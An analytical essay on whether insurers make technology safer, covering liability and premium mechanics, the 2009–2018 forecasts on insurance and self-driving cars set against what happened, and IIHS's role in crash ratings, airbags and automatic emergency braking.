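# Insurers and automated driving: what was forecast, what happened, and what it implies for frontier AI

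## How an insurer can influence a risky technology

Car insurers cover the cost of crashes in exchange for a regular payment, the premium. Legal scholars and economists have long disagreed about whether insurers also decide which machines people use and how safely they use them. Self-driving cars offer a way to check, because the technology is new, the risk is physical and insurers were involved from the start.

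Insurers have good reason to want fewer crashes, though a weaker one than society as a whole, because they bear only about half the cost. Crashes in the United States killed an estimated 36,500 people and cost the country $340 billion in 2019, according to *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Private insurers paid about 54% of that cost and crash victims about 23%, according to the Idaho radio station KOZE's report on the same study.

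The term "self-driving" is applied to systems that do very different amounts of the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts them into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both while the human watches the road and remains responsible. Levels 0 to 2 are all driver assistance. A Level 3 system does all the driving under set conditions, but a human must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi (a taxi with no driver), also does all the driving under set conditions, but needs no human ready to take over. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. The levels matter to insurers because they help establish whether the human or the system was driving, and so who may owe damages.

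### Who pays after a crash

Suppose a driver runs into the back of another car. In most US states, the driver at fault owes the people harmed, and the driver's liability insurance pays them. Liability insurance covers harm to others for which the insured person or company is legally responsible. In car insurance, one part pays for damage to the other car and another pays for injuries. Damage to the driver's own car falls under separate, "first-party" cover. A minority of states have no-fault rules, under which most injured people claim first from their own insurer, whoever caused the crash.

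First-party and liability insurers have reason to discourage different things, as law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. A heavy sport-utility vehicle protects its occupants but does more damage to everyone else. A first-party insurer has reason to consider only the protection, while a liability insurer pays for the damage and can charge higher premiums for it.

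The driver at fault rarely pays anything personally. Under the usual car policy, the insurer hires the defence lawyer and can settle the claim without consulting the customer (Baker and Swedloff, 2013, *Regulation by Liability Insurance*). Even when the damages exceed the policy's limit, drivers almost never contribute their own money.

Without insurance, most drivers would not be worth suing because they could not pay the damages they might owe. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof. A driver with $20,000 in savings who causes a $500,000 injury can lose only the $20,000, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them less than if they could pay in full. Companies can be judgment-proof too if the accident is big enough, since bankruptcy caps what they pay.

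Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy when people could not pay for the damage they might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the premium charges them for the expected loss in advance and spreads it over time, so they still pay for the risk. Insurance has to be compulsory because nobody gains by insuring against a debt they could escape anyway. It improves behaviour only to the extent that the insurer can observe how careful customers are and price accordingly.

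Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia require drivers to carry liability insurance, according to *Uninsured Motorists* (2023) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. New Hampshire is the exception, but it requires insurance for drivers who have failed to pay for a past accident. The 49 states included Virginia, where owners could pay a fee to register an uninsured car until July 1, 2024 (Virginia DMV, *New Laws Take Effect, Today, July 1, 2024*, 2024). That fee had risen from $15 in 1958 to $500 (WTOP, *By July all Virginia drivers will need to have vehicle insurance*, 2024). Despite these requirements, about one US motorist in eight had no insurance in 2019, with state rates ranging from 3.1% in New Jersey to 29.4% in Mississippi.

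### How a premium is built

An insurer starts from what it expects to pay out. Claim frequency is how often claims arise per vehicle or mile, claim severity is how much each one costs, and their product is the loss cost. Average figures for recent models appear in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Property damage liability coverage* (2025), from a research body that US car insurers fund. For damage to other people's property they come to:

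2.0 claims per 100 vehicles a year × $6,015 per claim ≈ $120 per vehicle a year

(The institute's total is $118; the difference is due to rounding.) Injuries to others add $193 a year in states with fault-based rules, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Bodily injury liability coverage* (2025). Those claims are less than half as common, but the average one costs $24,281. The insurer then adds its administrative costs and a margin.

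If a braking system prevents a fifth of the property claims and the average claim stays the same size, the loss cost falls from $120 to $96. But the system may mostly prevent slow, cheap collisions, which would raise the average size of the remaining claims. If that average rises by 10%, the loss cost falls only to about $106. An insurer that considered only the number of claims would give too large a discount.

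The averages also hide wide differences between vehicles. Four-door minicars cost 58% more than average in property claims, and small sports cars 55% less. The institute attributes the sports cars' low claim frequency to their owners driving them less. A low premium can therefore reflect who drives a car, and how much, as well as how the car behaves.

### The means of influence

Price is the form of influence that customers notice. When an insurer charges less for a safer car, a vague future liability becomes a difference in the customer's bill today. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such premiums to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others. The customer can buy the safety device or pay the higher premium, whereas a government standard binds everyone. One of their examples is LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars, for which insurers often gave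 a 20% discount. Baker and Swedloff found little econometric work on whether premiums change how people drive, but the studies they cite suggest that they do. Accident rates rose where regulators held premiums down, and fell after the introduction of a "bonus-malus" scale, which ties the premium to the driver's record.

An insurer can use the conditions of its contract to require certain safety practices, leave the customer to bear the first part of each loss (a deductible), or cap what it will pay. It can also refuse to cover a named kind of loss (an exclusion). These conditions do very little in ordinary car liability insurance. The liability part has no deductible, and the cap worries hardly any drivers, because few have heard of anyone having to pay the amount above it. Exclusions can even work against safety, because an insurer has no money at stake in preventing a loss it has excluded.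 Home insurance policies exclude intentional injuries, so insurers rarely pay for gun violence, and Baker and Swedloff report that outside gun clubs insurers make no apparent effort to prevent it.

Refusing cover is potentially an insurer's strongest means of influence. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) describes insurers as gatekeepers who determine who may engage in an activity when the law or a lender requires insurance for it. A refusal prevents the activity only if no rival will sell the cover and the customer cannot do without an outside insurer. A large company can often do without one by self-insuring, which means keeping the risk on its own balance sheet or in an insurer that it owns (a captive).

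An insurer's other means of influence depend on the information it gets from monitoring. Pollution insurers send engineers to inspect how a landfill is built, and some car insurers record how, when and how far a customer drives, a practice called telematics. Yet insurers seldom tell customers what to do. Logue finds this surprising, given how much they know, and suggests that the law may discourage them. In most states, an insurer that does a safety inspection carelessly can be liable to people who get hurt as a result.

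Insurers also pay for research. No single driver would finance a crash test, because most of the benefit goes to other people, but insurers can pool their money and share the savings from fewer claims. US car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well new cars protect people in a crash. Car insurers also lobby, most famously for compulsory airbags. Baker and Swedloff consider research and lobbying the car insurers' most significant work on preventing losses, ahead of anything in the individual policy. Both work indirectly, since a manufacturer still has to change the car or a government has to write the rule.

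The last way an insurer can influence driving is through how it settles claims after a crash. Courts ask whether a driver took reasonable care, which is slow and expensive to establish in every case. Claims adjusters instead use rules of thumb, such as presuming that the rear driver is to blame in a rear-end collision. Ben-Shahar and Logue count this as a kind of rule-making, because it turns a vague legal standard into something drivers can follow. Insurers also learn from claims files what goes wrong and how often, and they use this to set prices.

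### Does insurance make people safer?

An old objection to this is that insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people have less incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. A fully insured driver has less to fear from a crash than one who would lose their house over it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters on the road. Baker and Swedloff doubt that liability insurance makes drivers careless, because a crash is nearly as likely to injure the driver as anyone else, and fear of a lawsuit adds little to fear of death. Trout cites contrary evidence from a 2004 study of traffic deaths, in which Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong signs of moral hazard as more drivers took out insurance. Trout also notes that comparisons of no-fault and fault-based states have found no conclusive difference in accident rates. The fear-of-death argument looks weaker for a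 robotaxi company, because its managers are not in the car.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) countered this objection in *Outsourcing Regulation*, arguing that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government does. An insurer already gathers data on risk to set prices. Unlike a government agency, it loses money when it misjudges that risk. Once it has collected the premium, every accident the customer avoids saves it money. The claim of regulation by insurance is that insurers, by protecting their own money, make the insured behave more safely than liability alone would. Some of the better evidence comes from workplaces, where tying premiums to an employer's injury record appears to have improved safety, especially at larger firms.

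Baker and Swedloff use the same framework but are less hopeful, because the results vary so much between kinds of insurance. Their cautionary example is the insurance that companies buy against lawsuits from shareholders. Two senior people at one such insurer wrote detailed safety recommendations for a customer. The customer sent them back and did not want a copy in its files, since a written warning could be used as evidence against it in a later lawsuit. An insurer saves money whether it reduces harm or only reduces its customers' liability for that harm.

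Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the most sweeping criticism in 2022. They argued that most of what insurers do about risk only limits the extra loss that insurance itself causes. In their view, a deductible is the part of a risk that the customer has not insured, so it makes little sense to credit the insurer with the care customers take because of it. Trout grants that they have a point about deductibles but calls it misleading, since even a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

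Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, offers a test that both camps could use. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. Put in symbols, let H be the harm without insurance, M the harm added because insured people take less care, and R the harm that the insurer prevents:

harm with insurance = H + M − R

Insurance reduces harm below its uninsured level (H) only when the insurer prevents more harm (R) than carelessness adds (M). Say a town would have 100 crashes a year without insurance. Insurance makes drivers a little careless, which adds 8 crashes, and the insurer's discounts and inspections prevent 5. The town then has 103 crashes a year, 3 more than it would without insurance, even though the insurer did prevent 5.

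The possible gain is also limited, because insurers would have nothing to correct if people already faced the full cost of the harm they do and weighed it sensibly. Trout therefore looks first for a reason people take too little care, such as being judgment-proof or overconfident, and then at whether insurers are likely to fix it. Insurers tend to try harder with a few large commercial customers than with millions of households, because inspecting one company costs far less than inspecting every driver. By that reasoning, a robotaxi fleet should get more of an insurer's attention than the same number of family cars.

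Nobody observes R directly, and other people are usually working on the same problem. Insurers lobbied for airbags, but the government wrote the requirement and manufacturers fitted the airbags. Anyone who credits insurers with making a technology safer therefore has to show what the insurers did, such as offering a discount, refusing cover or publishing a rating. They also have to show what changed on the road afterwards, such as the number of crashes, their cost or which cars people bought, and consider whether a regulator, a court, a manufacturer or buyers could have brought about the same change without the insurers.

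## What was forecast between 2009 and 2018

Five predictions about how insurers and automated driving would affect each other recurred in what researchers, consultants and insurers published between 2009 and 2018. Forecasters expected car insurance to shrink and liability to move from drivers to manufacturers. They also expected insurers to speed the adoption of safer systems through discounts, to have a say in which vehicles could operate, and to use telematics to charge people based on how they drove.

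Some of the earliest forecasts came from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. In *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009) mainly examined whether liability law would hold the technology back, but they also discussed insurers. They wrote it for a Californian transport research programme, though one of the two RAND groups involved also takes grants from corporations and trade associations.

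The other forecasters had more to gain. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace where insurers cover unusual risks. Celent sells technology research to financial companies, and the consultancies KPMG and PwC advise insurers for a fee. KPMG's main report ends with a page headed "KPMG can help". A consultancy that predicts upheaval is also advertising its services, which is a reason to check its numbers but not to dismiss them.

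### Car insurance would shrink

In the most extreme version of this forecast, which Kalra and colleagues put in a footnote, people might no longer need separate car insurance if the technology prevented enough crashes. Health and home insurance could pay for injuries, as they do after a bicycle crash. Kalra and colleagues could not say how far crashes would have to fall. RAND repeated the idea in *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2014), a guide for policymakers, but thought it unlikely in the near term because state law and insurance markets would have to change substantially.

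In 2012, Celent asked what would happen when there were almost no car accidents, and thought a large fall in premiums was plausible enough for insurers to plan for. It was more confident in *The End of Auto Insurance* (Light, 2016), which modelled how telematics, driver assistance and driverless cars would affect losses up to 2030. Celent concluded that car insurers' business would probably shrink over the next 15 years and keep shrinking after that. The figures people remember came from consultancies, but Lloyd's also expected a substantial fall in claims, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Driverless cars to reduce motor claims* (2014).

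Early in 2015, PwC predicted that car insurance losses would fall by a modest 10% by 2025 and 20% by 2035, mostly because of safety technology in cars that people still drove, Insurance Journal reported. KPMG's *Marketplace of change* (2015) made a far more dramatic headline forecast, that personal car insurance could shrink by 60% within 25 years.

KPMG expected accidents per vehicle to fall by 80% between 2013 and 2040, to about 9 a year for every 1,000 vehicles. It also expected the average accident to cost more, rising from almost $14,000 to roughly $35,000, because the cars would contain expensive technology. The loss cost per vehicle therefore changes by:

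0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5

That only halves the loss cost. Total losses fall by less, 41%, from about $145 billion to $85 billion, because KPMG also assumed greater exposure (more insured vehicles or driving). On its rounded figures, the greater exposure adds about 17% to losses.

The rest of the 60% comes from a change in who buys the insurance, because KPMG's headline figure covers only personal policies, which households buy. KPMG expected households to use shared fleets more, which commercial policies cover, and manufacturers to need more product liability insurance, which pays when a defective product causes harm. The dollar amounts below are calculated from KPMG's rounded totals and percentages.

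| Type of insurance | Losses in 2013 | Losses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal car insurance | $126 billion (87%) | $49 billion (58%) |
| Commercial car insurance | $19 billion (13%) | $24 billion (28%) |
| Product liability | none | $12 billion (14%) |
| Total | $145 billion | $85 billion |

The personal share drops to two-thirds of its former size, and multiplying the three changes together gives the headline:

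0.5 × 1.17 × 0.67 ≈ 0.39

Personal insurers would therefore pay about 61% less. If they kept their 87% share, they would pay about $74 billion in 2040. So about $25 billion of the $77 billion fall in their payments would move to other kinds of policy. On total losses, KPMG's forecast of a 41% fall by 2040 is also much closer to PwC's 20% by 2035 than the headlines suggest.

KPMG was less clear about how much of the rise in cost per accident was inflation. In 2015 it attributed the rise to more expensive vehicles, but in a later version of the model it described the rise as broadly in line with inflation. If inflation explained all of it, the loss per vehicle would fall by the full 80% in real terms. Chris Nyce of KPMG told Insurance Journal that the shrinkage "in real terms may be even greater". Comparing the forecast with actual losses therefore gives a different result depending on whether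 the losses are adjusted for inflation.

In 2017 KPMG updated its forecast to a 71% contraction by 2050, which Automotive Fleet's *Auto Insurance Industry Could Shrink 70% by 2050* (2017) presented as an even greater decline than the earlier 60%. The two percentages appear to measure different things. The 60% covered only personal policies, while the 71% covers all three types of insurance in the more extreme of two cases. KPMG's *From First Gear to Full Torque* (2018), a slide presentation of the updated model, shows total losses falling from $192 billion in 2017 to $71 billion in 2050 in one case and to $55 billion, a drop of 71%, in the other. Like for like, KPMG's main forecast for total losses went from a fall of about 40% by 2040 to about 60% by 2050, and its forecast for personal insurance went from 60% to 80%. The new falls were larger, but KPMG had also allowed ten more years for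 them.

Both versions depended on when vehicles would become autonomous. KPMG assumed that all new vehicles would have autonomous capabilities from 2025, and that owners would replace or retrofit older ones over the following 15 years or more. The first assumption proved wrong. KPMG's *Automobile insurance in the era of autonomous vehicles* (2015) surveyed insurance executives whose companies collected almost $85 billion a year in car premiums. Most expected the change far in the future, if at all. About a third expected no material effect on the industry within ten years, and 68% had set aside none of their operating budget to prepare.

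Of these forecasts, only PwC's forecast of 10% by 2025 can already be checked in full. Celent's model runs to 2030, PwC's second figure is for 2035, and KPMG's totals are for 2040 and 2050.

### Discounts would speed adoption

Kalra and colleagues reasoned that human error causes most crashes, so systems that reduce error would reduce claims. They wrote that insurers "may offer discounts" to encourage drivers to buy such systems. Their example was a 20% discount in Europe for cars with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which slows the car when the vehicle ahead slows. They said in a footnote that they did not know whether the manufacturer was paying for part of the discount. If it was, the 20% overstates how much the insurers thought the systems reduced risk.

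The same report's conclusion made the forecast more firmly, stating that lower insurance costs "will encourage" drivers and insurers to adopt the technology. RAND repeated the prediction in 2014 with the same European example. KPMG (2016) agreed, writing that automatic emergency braking was already lowering premiums and that falling claims "should speed the uptake of autonomous vehicles".

For this to work, the discount has to be large enough to affect which car someone buys. KPMG's 2015 report quoted David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose research found 7–15% fewer property damage claims for vehicles with front crash prevention. At the recent average of about $120 per vehicle a year for such claims, that would save an insurer $8 to $18 a year. Savings on injury claims and on damage to the owner's own car would add to this, but the property damage savings alone are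 unlikely to affect anyone's choice of car.

KPMG listed eight factors that would drive adoption of the technology, including regulators' permission, consumer demand and ride-hailing services, but not cheaper insurance. People in its focus groups responded to shorter commutes, the chance to do other things on the way, and the ability to switch the system off. In KPMG's account, premiums fall because people have adopted the technology, which is nearly the reverse of RAND's forecast.

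The forecasters also disagreed about how quickly customers would see any savings. KPMG thought competition would force premiums down along with losses, and 71% of the executives it surveyed expected the premium per policy to fall. Tom Kavanaugh, a PwC partner, thought insurers might benefit at first because premiums would hold up while claims became less frequent. He also expected repairs to cost more and did not know which effect would be larger. Kalra and colleagues thought that if automation prevented most minor crashes but left a few very serious ones, insurers would find the remaining losses harder to predict, and premiums might fall less than the number of crashes.

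### Insurers would decide what could be deployed

It is hard to find anyone who made the strong form of this forecast, which is that insurers would judge some automated vehicles too dangerous, refuse to cover them, and so keep them off the road.

Lloyd's came closest, in *Autonomous vehicles* (2014), a report by Gillian Yeomans on driverless cars and drones. It said that because the potential losses might be high, a commercial market was "unlikely to evolve unless insurance is available" (quoted in Insurance Times). That would give insurers the power to block the technology, but the passage does not predict that they would do so. Lloyd's emphasised how insurers could help, by developing new policies and taking part in negotiations over regulation. It also thought that their scrutiny of new risks could help in developing adequate rules, which would leave the final decision with a regulator.

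RAND considered that manufacturers might have trouble getting insurance, and suggested that Congress respond by creating a reinsurance backstop, in which the government helps insurers cover the largest losses. This treated an insurer's refusal as an obstacle for the government to remove. Someone who wanted insurers to act as a safety check would object, because the backstop could allow a vehicle onto the road that private insurers had examined and declined to cover.

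KPMG instead called federal and state regulators the "gatekeepers to usage", able to speed the technology up or "apply the brakes", and 55% of the executives it surveyed expected regulators to impede adoption.

The strong version warranted caution because the companies developing these vehicles included Google and General Motors, which were large enough to self-insure if insurers refused them. Even an insurer's agreement to provide cover is weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that the two sides found an acceptable price. A developer with a large research budget and a few dozen test cars could easily afford a very high premium per car.

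### Liability would move from drivers to manufacturers

RAND worked out this forecast in the most detail. Kalra and colleagues observed that people usually blame a crash on a driver and seldom on the design of the car. This makes less sense as a system does more of the driving. A lane-departure warning leaves the driver responsible. But if a car on autopilot hits the car in front, and its driver was using the system properly, the victim may have no at-fault driver to sue.

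The victim could still sue the manufacturer, but product liability cases cost more and take longer than ordinary car claims. Kalra and colleagues therefore thought no-fault insurance might become more attractive.

Some forecasters worried that manufacturers would delay life-saving systems because they would be liable for more crashes. For example, a conventional model might have 1,000 crashes a year, with its manufacturer liable for 10 of them. If an automated version had only 200 crashes but the manufacturer was liable for all of them, it would be liable for 20 times as many crashes even though there were 800 fewer. RAND's 2014 guide quoted the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor, who thought this burden could doom the technology even if it was safer overall. Car manufacturers had already resisted airbags in the 1970s, partly because they feared being blamed for injuries that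 had previously been the driver's responsibility.

Uncertainty about liability made this worse, because courts could settle who was liable only by deciding real cases, and there would be no cases until somebody introduced the technology. RAND suggested several possible solutions, including a federal law overriding state liability claims, a rule that a human always counts as being in control, and having courts give manufacturers credit for the crashes their systems prevent. It saw drawbacks in all of these and was not sure that manufacturers needed protection.

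Kalra and colleagues were less worried about driver assistance. They expected some drivers to sue, claiming they had been misled about what a system could do, but thought manufacturers could protect themselves. They predicted that manufacturers would probably understate their systems' abilities in advertising. Some manufacturers were already monitoring whether drivers paid attention.

Others doubted that liability would cause much delay. KPMG expected "legal teething pains" that would create new business for insurers without slowing progress. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* pointed to electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent skids. The technology had saved thousands of lives without raising liability questions that courts could not resolve. It is a weaker precedent for a robotaxi than for driver assistance, because a car with stability control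 still has a driver to blame.

Forecasters also expected the shift to change who buys insurance, and from whom. Product liability made up 14% of losses in KPMG's 2015 forecast for 2040, but 34% or 57% in its later scenarios for 2050. The business magazine strategy+business predicted that insurance would come bundled with a new car, like satellite radio. The size of the change was still uncertain. Nine years after RAND's first report, *Rethinking Insurance and Liability in the Transformative Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Anderson, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) called for research to identify and quantify the effect on insurance coverage.

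### Telematics would let insurers price behaviour

Car insurers had long based their prices on a few facts about each driver, such as miles driven and traffic violations. KPMG called this a "snapshot" and expected insurers to replace it with continuous records of a vehicle's movements and its driver's decisions. It cited Metromile, a San Francisco insurer that sold usage-based policies to people who drove little, as a company already moving in this direction. KPMG also thought that insurers might base prices on how much a car drove itself, since owners would be able to switch the system off.

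This forecast did not depend on a technological breakthrough. Light noted in 2016 that telematics and driver assistance were in common use, while driverless cars were still in research and development. Celent's model therefore estimated the effect of telematics alone and combined with driver assistance.

Telematics helps an insurer distinguish careful drivers from careless ones, so it would become less useful if cars increasingly drove themselves, as was also predicted. In *Who's in the driving seat*, the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the policyholder's age and record to become less relevant, and the car's make and model more important, as cars approached full automation. Insurers would also need to know the conditions, such as bad weather, in which a particular system stopped working well.

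Telematics would therefore be most useful if automation arrived late. In *Re-Rethinking the End of Auto Insurance* (2019), Celent lowered its estimate of how much autonomous vehicles would affect car insurance and raised its estimate for telematics. Some manufacturers had promised fully autonomous cars by about 2020, but by 2019 few if any still did.

Insurers would also need access to the data. KPMG asked what would happen if a manufacturer or a company like Google controlled it. Its report opens with a fictional account of 2030 in which technology companies own the dashboard data and use it to start their own insurance businesses.

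## Crash ratings and automatic braking

Insurers have influenced car design far more through crash tests, published ratings and lobbying than through discounts, which many of the forecasts assumed would speed up safer technology. They did much of the testing, rating and lobbying jointly, through an institute they had founded 50 years before RAND's first report.

### An institute paid for by insurers

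Three insurance associations, representing 80% of the US car insurance market, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. For its first decade the institute mainly supported work by universities and other safety groups. It became a research organisation in 1969 under William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first federal highway safety chief. In 1972 it launched the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which collects insurers' claims and publishes the losses for each make and model. More than 100 insurers now support IIHS, and together they write 94% of private car liability premiums in the United States.

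Insurers at first sided with car manufacturers, who blamed crashes on drivers and preferred driver education to design standards (Wiley, 2014, *Access to Health Care as an Incentive for Healthy Behavior*). Injury researchers eventually convinced insurers that better vehicle design would save more lives and more money. Insurers had been paying for crashes all along, but that financial motive was not enough until researchers showed them where they could save.

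### The fight over airbags

Airbags appealed to federal regulators because few Americans wore seat belts, and an airbag protects people without any action on their part. The government first proposed a rule on automatic protection in 1969. A requirement did not cover every new car and light truck until September 1998, largely because manufacturers fought the idea and successive administrations changed course.

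In 1973 Allstate offered 30% off medical and no-fault injury cover to customers who bought General Motors' new airbag option, and it ran advertisements promoting the technology. The discount applied only to the part of the premium that covers injuries to people in the customer's own car. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) reports that the incentives of that period had little effect on what people bought.

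Insurers had more success in court. In 1981 the Transportation Department under Ronald Reagan withdrew a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags because it expected manufacturers to choose automatic belts that people could disconnect, according to LSU Law's timeline of the dispute. State Farm and other insurers sued. When the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1983, an insurers' association and New York's superintendent of insurance were on State Farm's side. The justices ruled that the department could not drop the rule without a proper explanation. They said that if people would disconnect the belts, the department should at least have considered requiring airbags.

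The ruling preserved the requirement but did not put airbags in cars. A new rule in 1984 called for automatic protection in all cars by the 1990 model year but still let manufacturers use automatic belts. State Farm and others challenged that rule too, in the D.C. Circuit case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* (1986). In 1991, Congress passed a law that effectively required airbags.

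By then insurers were offering much larger incentives. In 1988 USAA, a Texas insurer, announced a $300 bonus for policyholders who bought or leased a car with an airbag. It also doubled its discount on injury cover from 30% to 60%, and planned prizes such as cruises for the salespeople who sold the cars. State Farm and Nationwide offered discounts of 30–40%. Abeles and colleagues could not tell how much these offers achieved, because buyers increasingly wanted airbags anyway. They cite one estimate that the average buyer would pay $331 for a driver's airbag in 1991 and $512 in 1994.

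Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston, the economists who made that estimate, called the spread of airbags a "rational market outcome". All the industry people Abeles and colleagues interviewed disagreed, ranking regulation as the main cause and consumer demand second. On either view, the discounts mattered much less than other causes. There is a stronger case that the lawsuit made a difference, since the 1981 withdrawal would have stood unless somebody challenged it, though New York's regulator might have done so without the insurers.

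### How much of the fall in deaths was the insurers' doing?

People who want insurers to play a similar role in other fields often cite this history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that IIHS's ratings and its lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Dattani and Kvist co-founded an AI insurance company, and Trout consults for it.

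The 90% is about right as a description of the century, but most of the fall came too early for IIHS to have caused it. The United States had roughly 18 road deaths per 100 million miles in 1925, about 5 in 1959 and about 1.7 in the late 1990s. In absolute terms, the share of the fall that came before IIHS existed is:

(18 − 5) ÷ (18 − 1.7) ≈ 80%

That comparison is slightly unfair to IIHS, because a higher rate can fall by more in absolute terms. The rate fell by about 72% before 1959 and by another 66% afterwards, so the later proportional decline was nearly as large.

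IIHS can claim credit for only some of the later progress. It did little research of its own before 1969 and didn't rate cars in crash tests until 1995. Airbags weren't required in all new cars until 1998, when most cars on the road were older. Over the same decades, the federal government set safety standards for new vehicles, states passed seat belt laws, engineers built safer roads, and emergency medicine improved.

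These causes are also hard to separate because insurers helped bring about some of the rules. IIHS crash tests showed that fuel systems leaked and caught fire in rear-end collisions, which led to new federal requirements. Its research on drinking ages provided evidence for the laws that set a minimum age of 21 in every state. It is fair to say that insurers contributed to the fall in deaths, but the 90% figure doesn't measure how much.

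To mark its 50th anniversary, IIHS crashed a 1959 Chevrolet Bel Air into a 2009 Chevrolet Malibu. The space around the Malibu's occupants stayed intact, while the Bel Air's collapsed. The crash showed that cars had become safer, but manufacturers had been responding to regulators, courts and buyers as well as to insurers.

### How ratings change cars

The evidence for ratings is stronger than the evidence for discounts. In IIHS's first crash test, in which part of a car's front hits a barrier, about half of the vehicles at first earned marginal or poor ratings, the two lowest. Since the 2013 model year, virtually all have earned the highest rating, good. Results improved similarly after IIHS introduced tests of side protection, head restraints and roof strength. Cars that do best across the tests win the Top Safety Pick award or the more demanding Top Safety Pick+.

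Crash ratings can make cars safer without changing anyone's premium. Some buyers check the ratings, so a manufacturer whose car scores badly redesigns it to avoid losing sales to competitors that score well. Everyone who buys the new design gets the protection, including people who have never heard of IIHS.

That is IIHS's own account, and manufacturers had other reasons to improve, including NHTSA's crash ratings. But the same thing has happened after so many different tests that coincidence is unlikely. The history of one test also suggests that manufacturers were responding to IIHS in particular. In that test, only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and most vehicles did badly when IIHS introduced it. After several years of improvement, IIHS added a passenger-side version to encourage manufacturers to protect both sides, which suggests that some had concentrated on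 the side IIHS was measuring. Ratings evidently influence design, but they may improve little beyond what the test covers.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. Most cars with AEB also have forward collision warning, which alerts the driver first. Manufacturers developed the technology, and insurers' main early contribution was evidence that it worked.

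HLDI's first study of such a system found that Volvo's City Safety prevented crashes. By July 2012, HLDI had claims data on several manufacturers' systems. Automotive Fleet (2012) reported that forward collision systems were reducing claims, particularly for damage to other vehicles. HLDI could notice this early because its member insurers send it claims from most of the country's insured cars.

IIHS began rating front crash prevention in 2013. From 2014, a car needed at least a basic rating to win Top Safety Pick+. In January 2016, IIHS published its first study of police-reported crashes. It found about 40% fewer rear-end crashes with automatic braking and 23% fewer with a warning alone (CollisionWeek, *IIHS Reports Automatic Braking Reduces Rear End Crashes*, 2016).

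The best check on these results comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that insurers do not fund. Its 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, combined equipment records from nine manufacturers with police reports from 16 states. It compares crashes that AEB might prevent with crashes that it should not affect, which helps account for differences in how much people drive. For instance, if cars without AEB hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with AEB did so 51 times for every 100, the estimated reduction would be 49%.

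That is close to what PARTS found. Newer systems reduced crashes more than older ones (53% against 44%). The reduction was larger, at 55%, for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Pedestrian braking was much less effective, reducing crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by about 8.5%.

Insurance claims fall by much less than rear-end crashes do, even for the same cars. The figures below also draw on IIHS (2024), which summarises studies of the Nissan Rogue, and IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), which covers HLDI's analysis of Mazdas.

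| Source | What researchers compared | Reduction with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| CollisionWeek, on IIHS's 2016 study | Police-reported rear-end crashes | About 40% |
| PARTS | Police-reported crashes in which the car struck the one ahead, model years 2015–23 | 49% |
| IIHS | Police-reported front-to-rear crashes, 2017–19 Nissan Rogues | 49% |
| IIHS | Property damage liability claims, 2017–19 Nissan Rogues | 8% |
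| IIHS | Property damage liability claims, 2015–23 Mazdas | 13% |

In the Rogue, AEB halved the crashes it was designed to prevent but reduced property damage claims by only 8%, because most claims come from other kinds of crash, many of them low-speed bumps in car parks. All of these studies compare cars with and without AEB, and none had data on whether it was switched on. Drivers who choose a car with AEB may also be more careful than average. The studies adjust for some of these differences, but they are not randomised experiments.

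### From a pledge to a federal rule

In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA brokered a voluntary commitment by 20 manufacturers, which together sold more than 99% of new vehicles in the US. They agreed to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. Stellantis was the last to meet the commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

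The commitment set a low standard. One way to qualify was to slow a car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, so a system that still hit the target at 15 mph in the 25 mph test could pass. IIHS, the insurers' institute, had required the same level for an "advanced" rating in its original test, so it had written the technical standard as well as helping to negotiate the deal.

Insurers were not solely responsible for the adoption of AEB. Manufacturers were dealing with a regulator that could have required it if they refused, and some were fitting it before anyone asked. IIHS says only that its ratings "helped speed" adoption, which seems reasonable. Nearly all new cars had AEB years before any federal rule would require it.

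*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) recounts how Congress ordered an automatic braking rule in 2021 and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. The rule is far more demanding than the 2016 commitment. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and start braking for an imminent collision at up to 90 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

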